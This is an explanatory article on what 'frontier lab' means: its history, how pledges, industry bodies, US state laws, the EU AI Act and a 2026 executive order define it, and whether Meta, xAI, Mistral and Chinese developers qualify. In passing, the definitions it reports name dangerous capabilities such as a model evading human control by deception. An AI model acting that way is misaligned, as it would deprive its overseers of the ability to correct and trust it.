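# The term "frontier lab" and the AI companies it covers

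## What "frontier lab" means and where the term came from

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. "Frontier AI company" means the same thing. People who use either term nearly always include OpenAI (which develops ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Many would add Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, with less confidence. People disagree about which other companies qualify. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, listed seven frontier models in May 2026, including models from Mistral of France and DeepSeek of China.

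Everyday definitions of "frontier lab" are loose. In *Frontier AI Companies*, a short reference entry for readers of the forum LessWrong, Arnold and Greenblatt describe companies that are "pushing the limits" of AI capabilities, and add that people sometimes say "frontier lab" or "AI lab" instead of "frontier AI company". The description doesn't specify how close to the limit a company has to be, who measures this, or whether a company that is only trying to reach the limit counts.

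### Models, compute and weights

A *foundation model* is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many different tasks. The most familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots. Developers build them in two phases, according to the UK government's October 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI*. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word over and over across millions or billions of documents, and improves by learning from its mistakes. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller, curated set of examples to shape how it behaves. AlphaFold, by contrast, is very good at predicting the structure of proteins but useless for other tasks. People in the field call such systems "narrow", and a company that made only narrow systems would not ordinarily count as a frontier lab, however good they were.

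*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It matters because models get predictably better with more of it, and because it is too expensive for most organisations. According to the UK government's paper, training compute grew by a factor of 55 million over the previous decade, as spending rose from a few pounds by single researchers to many millions by companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) estimated that a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that later appeared in legislation, would cost roughly $100 million or more in compute alone.

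Compute is only a rough guide to capability, though, because algorithms improve. The UK government cited research suggesting that better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed for a given level of performance each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about an eighth as much compute in three years.

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Weights can also leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, but within about a week users had posted them on several websites, according to Anderljung and colleagues.

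*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The next month, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model, spending less than $600 in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Cheap methods like this let an organisation get fairly close to the best models without spending as much as the first developers did. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Many more organisations can therefore be described as "near the frontier" than "at the frontier".

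### The two words

"Lab" is probably a leftover. DeepMind, which started in London in 2010, and OpenAI, which followed in 2015, spent their early years mainly as research organisations: they hired academics, published papers and sold very little. People called them labs, and kept doing so once they had products and customers. By March 2023 Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) could refer to "AI labs" without explanation. (Whether the word still suits companies of this kind is a separate dispute.)

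"Frontier" refers to an edge that moves. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 guide for people who work on AI policy, gives the example of GPT-4, which was cutting-edge at the time and so counted as frontier, but would presumably stop counting once OpenAI released a much more powerful successor. This makes "frontier lab" an unusual category, because a company that does nothing new for two years has very likely dropped out of it.

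The adjective "frontier" is much older than the AI industry. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the origin of the phrase, cites a 1955 example of "frontier technology" from the Oxford English Dictionary, about guided missiles. "Frontier AI" began to appear in news databases around 2018, often in coverage of China. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported that the country's science minister wanted a new generation of experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". In these early uses, the phrase meant advanced research and did not suggest danger or refer to a particular group of companies.

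In October 2023, Jack Stilgoe, a critic of the British government's AI agenda, wrote that OpenAI had coined the term. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked for a source and pointed to *Frontier AI Regulation* as the first proper definition he could find. Stilgoe was wrong about who first put the two words together, which happened at least five years earlier, but his claim has some truth if it refers to the term's present meaning. OpenAI staff helped write the papers that established that meaning, as did staff of Google DeepMind, universities and policy institutes.

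### How "frontier" spread in 2023

Anthropic was already using the word in something like its modern sense in the March essay. It said a major reason it existed was to do safety research on "frontier" systems (the quotation marks are Anthropic's), which required an institution able to work with large models. Here the word was starting to describe a kind of organisation as well as a kind of model.

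A definition followed in May 2023, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues. The paper argued that developers should test their models for dangerous abilities such as cyberattack and deception. It loosely defined the frontier as models that are close to, or above, the average capability of the most capable existing models and that also differ from other models in scale, design, or the resulting mix of abilities. Danger is not part of the definition, but the paper argues separately that such models are riskier, since a more capable model can do more harm and researchers understand a novel one less well. It also uses the phrase "frontier AI developers" without defining it.

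In July, Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety", such as helping a non-expert design and make a biological weapon or evading human control by deception. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they wanted would have to start before anyone knew what a model was able to do. They thought no model then in use appeared to be that dangerous, so their definition covered few if any existing models and was aimed at the next generation.

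The paper's definition of the term, which is the best known, depends on how dangerous a model might be. The paper acknowledges that this creates a difficulty, because a regulator has to judge the danger before knowing whether the rules for dangerous models apply. Some contributors preferred to leave danger out and define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, for instance by using more training compute than any system already on the market. An appendix suggested a fixed compute threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, as a possible proxy. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which based its definition on capability relative to other models.

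The British government then went back and forth between the two ideas. It announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. The taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) promised government researchers the resources they would find at "leading companies like Anthropic, DeepMind, or OpenAI". On the day of the name change, the technology news site UKTN (2023) reported a definition based on danger, which covered models that could "severely threaten public safety and global security". Ministers also cited this danger when they explained the new name to Parliament in their *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), where they referred to "frontier AI organisations".

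The definition used for the international summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 again left out danger. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) briefing defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and mentioned risk only as the reason for holding the meeting. The word "today's" is ambiguous. If it refers to autumn 2023, nearly every serious model released since then qualifies, and the number keeps growing. If it refers to the day the definition is read, models stop qualifying as more advanced ones appear. According to the UK government's account of the summit, the countries present agreed "an initial mutual understanding of frontier AI".

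"Frontier" is one of many terms used for advanced AI. Matthijs Maas's literature review, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, collected 101 definitions of 69 such terms. "Foundation model" describes how a system is made and what it can be adapted to, and sets no minimum level of ability. "General-purpose AI", the term in the EU's AI Act, has a similarly low threshold. Legal writing has also produced longer terms, such as "dual-use foundation models" and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* mentions as alternatives.

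The closest alternative name for these organisations was "AGI lab", after artificial general intelligence. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) used it for any organisation with the stated goal of building AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The paper named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so in 2023 people could use either term for the same companies. The criteria differ, however, because an organisation can qualify as an AGI lab by its stated goal alone, without having built a model.

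### Three readings

Maas found three ways to define "frontier model" precisely: by compute, by capability relative to other models, and by dangerous capability. The ambiguity changes slightly when people apply "frontier" to companies. They may mean that a company has a leading model now, that it has the money, chips and intention to compete for the lead, or that it builds models that could cause severe harm. A company can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others, as some invented examples show.

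A hypothetical company in the spring of 2023 has as its only asset a model that beats all others on general tests. It has spent its money, its researchers have left, and its owners plan to live off subscriptions for as long as customers keep paying. Its model, like all others in use at the time, is not capable of catastrophic harm, according to Anderljung and colleagues' assessment.

A contender might have ten billion dollars, a data centre full of new chips, a stated aim of overtaking OpenAI, and a first training run planned for next spring. It would not yet have any model, let alone a leading or dangerous one. But anyone listing the companies that will matter in two years would still need to include it.

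Finally, a firm of twenty people might download an open-weight model well behind the best and fine-tune it on virology until it could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The firm could not afford to train a large model from scratch and would not want to. Almost nobody would call it a frontier lab, but its product would count as frontier AI under Anderljung and colleagues' definition, which explicitly includes a foundation model adapted to pose a severe risk in one narrow field.

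In ordinary talk, people often don't distinguish between these meanings because the best-known companies fit more than one. OpenAI and Anthropic have leading models and are clearly competing to build the next ones. Sexton reports that by the spring of 2026 both were also restricting access to their latest models because the models were so effective at cyber offence and defence. Speakers don't need to specify which meaning they intend for those two companies, but the distinction matters for a company that spends heavily and still trails, or one that gives away a strong model it built cheaply.

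### From the model to the organisation

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, Anderljung and colleagues and the British government each defined a kind of model. On definitions like theirs, a company becomes a frontier lab by training a model that qualifies. Extending the term from models to companies is a bigger step than it sounds, because a model is fixed at a particular date while a company continues to operate.

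People keep calling a company a frontier lab even when it doesn't have the single best model, a title that changes hands with every major release. Shevlane and colleagues' phrase "close to, or exceeding" also lets a model fall slightly short of the best, though they concede that working out the average capability of the best models takes many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them. A company that qualifies because it is trying to reach the frontier should lose the label when it runs out of money or stops trying, though outsiders may not learn of this until later.

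If frontier models are defined by their potential for severe harm, a model stays in the category after someone else builds a better one, because it can still do the same harm. Maas warns that rules tied to a moving frontier could fail to cover models that have fallen behind it but can still do damage. A model could leave the category for other reasons, such as society improving its defences, which Anderljung and colleagues allow for. A company might therefore count as a frontier lab for years because of one old model.

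Secrecy also makes frontier labs harder to identify, since a company's best model may not be public. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, so a ranking of companies by their products that year would have left Anthropic out. The company deployed Claude only after the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed.

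## How pledges, industry bodies and laws decide who qualifies

### The Seoul pledge

The best-known official list of frontier AI companies is the list of signatories to a pledge called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to it. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess and limit severe risks from its models. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

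Nine of the sixteen were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI of China. The chipmaker Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

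The pledge defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). This is close to the Bletchley definition but omits the ambiguous word "today's". Read literally, it covers only models at least as capable as the best. On that reading, most of the sixteen signatories had no frontier model when they signed.

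Companies without a frontier model could sign because the definition applies to models, not signatories. The commitments cover only a company's frontier models, so a company without one was mostly making promises about models it might build later. This largely explains why IBM and Samsung are on the list. The governments also wanted breadth. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, called the sixteen "the most significant AI technology companies around the world", which is a claim about their importance rather than about who had the best model. Two of the sixteen come from the host country, which is probably not a coincidence.

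Publishing the promised safety framework is a slightly harder test than signing the pledge. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page named six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had instead summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also assessed twelve developers.

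METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in only nine of the twelve frameworks; those from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had none. Cohere's mostly covered matters such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. A published framework is decent evidence that a company wants people to treat it as a frontier developer, but weak evidence about its models.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, tests for capability. For membership purposes, it defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary performance benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. Amazon and Meta joined the forum's four founders in May 2024.

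In December 2026, then, a model has to outperform everything that was already in wide use in December 2025, but not the models released since. A company eleven months behind the leader would pass. The developers of the best open-weight models were less than a year behind in late 2025, so they would presumably have passed then too. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition wider than "state of the art" to bring in more companies that could contribute to its work.

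To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company that passes must also meet the safety conditions on the Forum's *Membership* page, as it stood in 2024. It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and that it supports outside research and evaluation. It must also commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

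The capability condition is looser than it seems, because it covers any company with the expertise and resources to "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models. A large cloud company that mainly serves other companies' models could arguably meet it. The membership list is therefore a poor guide to who is at the frontier. A company with the best model in the world could be missing because it thinks the risks are overblown or doesn't want to pay for membership.

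### California, New York and Illinois

American state laws classify AI developers first by how much computation they use in training and then by revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A *large frontier developer* also had more than $500 million in gross revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework.

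The 10^26 figure entered American policy in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that it was a placeholder until the Department of Commerce wrote a replacement. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but legislators had already begun copying the number.

According to the legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), the bill's backers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million during drafting, one of several changes meant to satisfy opponents. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. The California Department of Technology now reviews the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and can only recommend changes to the legislature.

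New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois added yearly outside audits but kept California's definitions, and a bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, does the same. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the three state laws as reaching any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the developer is based (*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

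Outsiders can estimate whether a language model crosses the line with a common rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: one multiplication and one addition to make the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold, and using 17 trillion tokens would raise the total to 1.02 × 10^26, just over it.

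For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula includes only that fraction. It also covers only the initial training run, whereas the state laws add the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores). The formula could therefore give far too low a figure for a model that has had a lot of reinforcement learning.

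It also needs inputs that companies often keep secret. The research group Epoch AI estimates training compute from public information. As of May 2026, it tracked only three models above 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5), according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS concluded that the state laws would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI.

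This count very likely misses some frontier developers, because outsiders often have to guess how much compute a company used, while the company knows the figure. The count leaves out both Anthropic and Google, even though the California committee described Anthropic as a frontier developer in 2025.

New York's law requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and it requires the state to publish a list of those that have filed. The list will show which companies accept the legal label, but it will omit smaller frontier developers and any large developer that wrongly fails to file.

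### Hard cases under the state laws

A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has $400 million in revenue is a frontier developer but not a large one. It has to publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering things like the release date and intended uses, and it has to report serious safety incidents. It doesn't need a safety framework, though it would have needed one under the earlier $100 million threshold.

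Revenue is an odd measure here, since a start-up can raise ten billion dollars from investors and sell nothing. Such a company becomes a frontier developer on the day it begins a big enough training run, but it doesn't enter the large category until the year after its sales pass $500 million. Under the affiliates clause, a small AI subsidiary can count as large because its parent's revenue is included. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI.

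The definition is harder to apply to distillation, in which a company trains a small model on the outputs of a much larger one. Suppose the small model becomes as capable as the large one after only 10^25 operations. Read literally, the law doesn't count it as a frontier model, because nothing in the definition clearly adds the large model's compute to the small model's. If the same company trained both, it is still a frontier developer, though it could arguably release the small model without the report that a frontier model requires. If someone else trained the large model, the company may be outside the law altogether.

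*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) suggests that California may need to count the teacher model's compute to close this gap, though that compute would be difficult to trace. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but legislators dropped that provision. CSIS thinks they probably saw that other techniques could also produce small, powerful models, which a rule about distillation would miss.

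Curl concludes that Airbnb might technically qualify by fine-tuning someone else's model, even though its business has nothing to do with advancing AI. Airbnb has far more than $500 million in revenue and makes extensive use of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. The laws count compute from the original training run as well as later fine-tuning, so if a Qwen model exceeds the compute threshold, Airbnb's customer-service version does too. Airbnb might not know whether it qualifies, because Alibaba didn't disclose Qwen's training compute.

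Airbnb has a better defence under the statutory text than Curl allows. In New York, a frontier developer must be someone who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires, and the California bill had the same condition. A fine-tuner normally uses a tiny fraction of that. But the condition refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which includes the original training run, so a regulator could argue that the earlier compute counts against the fine-tuner. The more natural reading excludes Airbnb, but it also excludes companies like Cursor and Harvey, which Curl worries could build products with near-frontier abilities on open-weight models and face little oversight.

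Suppose a company trained a model just over the legal threshold in 2025, then gave up large training runs and is now years behind. It would still be a frontier developer in law, though people would no longer call it a frontier lab, because the definition covers any company that "has trained" a frontier model and sets no time limit. If its revenue fell, it could stop counting as a large frontier developer, but it would remain a frontier developer unless legislators changed the definition. Its remaining duties may be light, since many arise only when a developer releases something new.

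### The European Union and the White House

The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" instead of "frontier". Its definition is similar to the Seoul one, since a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, has such capabilities. By CSIS's count from Epoch AI's data, around eighteen models were above the EU threshold in May 2026, and three were above the American one.

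A developer over the EU's compute threshold can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, after considering factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. The threshold therefore only determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case. This approach handles companies that have fallen behind, and those that use distillation to build capable models with less compute, much better than the state laws do, but it gives officials more discretion and companies less certainty.

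The newest American test is based on a model's cyber capabilities rather than on compute or revenue. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, created the category of "covered frontier model". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, agencies develop classified benchmarks of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", a phrase the order doesn't define, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers receive their results only "as appropriate".

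Of the tests in use, this one defines the frontier most purely by danger, but the only danger it considers is hacking. It would not cover a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking. Outsiders also can't use the test to work out which companies are frontier labs, because they can't see the benchmarks.

The order's process is formally voluntary. A developer may ask whether its model is covered, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get access. The order disclaims any power to require a licence. But Wilson Sonsini warned that a covered model would be a strong candidate for export controls. CSIS reports that on 12 June the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

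### Ageing thresholds and company-based tests

Fixed compute thresholds go out of date, as Maldonado argued in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written in August 2026 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations when Biden's order introduced that figure. Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. Maldonado cites Epoch AI projections that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If these projections are about right, the legal term "frontier model" will soon cover fairly ordinary commercial products.

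The compute threshold also misses capable models that better algorithms or distillation allow developers to train with less compute. Reasoning models make this worse because they do much of their computing after training, while answering each question. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. That would keep the definition current, but a developer couldn't be sure whether its model was covered until someone had tested it, whereas it can estimate compute before training starts.

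Another option is to define the company directly, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They suggested spending on AI research and development as one possible criterion. Many of regulators' concerns, such as weak security or reckless use of unreleased models, are about the company rather than any one model. A spending test would also cover a rich newcomer before it had trained anything, and a company couldn't avoid it by finding a cheaper way to train.

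Curl proposes keeping the compute threshold but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google and Microsoft and exclude Airbnb. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover a developer that spent over $5 million on compute for a model and over $100 million on compute for all its models in the past year, according to CSIS. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

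A spending test would lead to disputes over what counts as AI research. A carmaker might spend billions on self-driving software without developing a general-purpose model, and companies have some freedom in how they label their costs. Budgets are also growing quickly, so a dollar threshold would need regular updating, like a compute threshold. The test would also miss the hypothetical firm that fine-tuned a model on virology, because that firm would have spent almost nothing.

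## Disputed members: Meta, xAI, Mistral, Chinese companies and open-weight developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, covers nine: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai (the name Zhipu uses outside China). A company could qualify if it had one of the most capable models available, or if it had one in the past and was still investing in new ones. The institute also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

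The institute judged capability by the 11 April 2026 rankings from Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of competing models. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research". DeepSeek released a much stronger model, V4, later that month. Moonshot AI, another Chinese start-up, didn't make the list. The list was already out of date when the index came out in July. That month, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which beat the best Anthropic and OpenAI models in Arena's tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

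### Meta

Meta has spent enough to be a contender. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure and paid $14 billion for a stake in Scale AI, largely to recruit Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's AI work. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) counts three claims in 2026 that Meta had caught up. Zuckerberg called the first Muse Spark model a world-class assistant in April, and Wang made similar claims for Muse Spark 1.3 in September and Muse Wonder in October. Meta's announcement of the last of these, *Muse Wonder* (2026), calls it "a frontier model".

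Outside scores give the claims mixed support. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis calculates by combining benchmarks. Only two Claude models scored higher, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). But in November Muse Wonder scored only 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), while Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

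Artificial Analysis changed its index between Meta's scores of 62 and 44, and scores from different versions aren't comparable, so the fall doesn't mean that Meta's models got worse. The *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists several of the earlier tests as "legacy". The 21-point gap to Claude in November is real, but it may overstate how far behind Meta is, since the score is for Muse Wonder and not for the separate Muse Wonder Full.

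*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that by late October Muse Wonder also ranked below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did too, and hardly anyone would drop OpenAI from the list of frontier labs for that. Meta's September result was close enough to the top for it to count as a frontier lab on most definitions. Its October claim to have matched ChatGPT and Claude looks overstated, at least on this index.

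### xAI and Mistral

The Future of Life Institute gave both xAI and Mistral an F for safety. Those grades are irrelevant to whether the companies are at the frontier, because a company can build an excellent model while taking few precautions.

xAI has the better case on capability. The institute included it without the kind of exception it made for DeepSeek, and Sexton counted its Grok 4.3 among the seven frontier models of May 2026. xAI is also one of the two companies whose models Epoch AI could place above the state laws' compute threshold.

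Mistral's case is weaker. Sexton's list includes Mistral Large 3, but the memo gives no minimum score, and Mistral had announced that model by February. The institute describes Mistral as the top European AI company, so the regional rule would have included it at almost any rank. In an evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, CAISI (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, referred to Chinese companies at the "domestic frontier". Mistral is at the European frontier in the same sense, but it is doubtful whether it is at the frontier worldwide.

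### How far behind the Chinese companies are

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so how far open models trail closed ones also shows roughly how far China trails the United States. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on an index designed for comparisons over time and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

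That figure depends on the date of measurement. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows each day until someone releases a better open model. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since about 24 October, when the gap was about 53 days. The earlier date makes more sense for judging the company than for judging what the public can download.

Other broad measures give somewhat longer gaps. Open models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026 on Epoch AI's index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a gap of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete.

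The choice of tests matters even more. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school exams and treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if V4 has an even chance of solving it.

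V4 did nearly as well as the American models on familiar public tests but much worse on a private one. It got 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, against 96% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and never published, it got 44% against 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open models trailing by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

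The most likely explanation is that developers train on material resembling the public tests, deliberately or not, and report the results that make them look good. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an obvious interest in American companies being ahead, but CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results. Its figure therefore deserves more weight than DeepSeek's.

The gap also varies by subject. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 comparison for Epoch AI, found that the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute reported a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

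However, Chinese models aren't always weakest at hacking. CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from December in general ability and one from February in hacking.

Kimi K3's abilities vary widely by task. A week after its success at front-end coding, British and American government testers asked it to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

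Almost all of these estimates put the lag between two and ten months, well within the Frontier Model Forum's twelve-month allowance. On any of the estimates, the models fail the Seoul definition read literally, because it requires a model to match the best. Better measurement wouldn't settle whether Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are frontier labs, because the disagreement is mostly about how much of a lag to allow. Even competitors can use the term loosely. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 lacks the safeguards of "other frontier models", which implies that it is one.

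### Does the newest Chinese model cross 10^26?

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It builds on K3, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. An estimate of the training compute needs that fraction and the number of training tokens, and both figures here are guesses. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo uses about one parameter in twenty, which for K3.1 Pro would mean 140 billion. With 30 trillion training tokens, the usual formula gives:

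6 × 140 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10^25

That is a quarter of the American threshold and two and a half times the European one. Doubling both guesses would put the model just over the American threshold. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, which the state laws count. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot said the new model had substantially more reinforcement learning than K3.

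Moonshot's model was probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. China's shortage of chips makes that estimate more plausible. China has received about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and the United States 72%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the estimate is right, Moonshot isn't a frontier developer under California law, even though its model outranked Meta's and OpenAI's in October.

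### Distillation

Some American officials argue that Chinese companies keep up mainly by distilling American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). If the officials are right, these companies are followers almost by definition, because distillation requires a better model to exist already.

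The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that K3's poor hacking results support the accusation. This is plausible because American companies put safeguards on the hacking abilities of their public models, so a company copying those models' answers would have few examples of hacking to learn from. But the evidence is weak, since GLM-5.3 is also Chinese and is very good at hacking, and GLM-5.2 was closer to the American models at hacking than in general. The argument won't work for K3.1 Pro either, because Moonshot says it deliberately reduced that model's ability to write attacks before releasing the weights.

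Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They have a point, since Meta has released a distilled model of its own. Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

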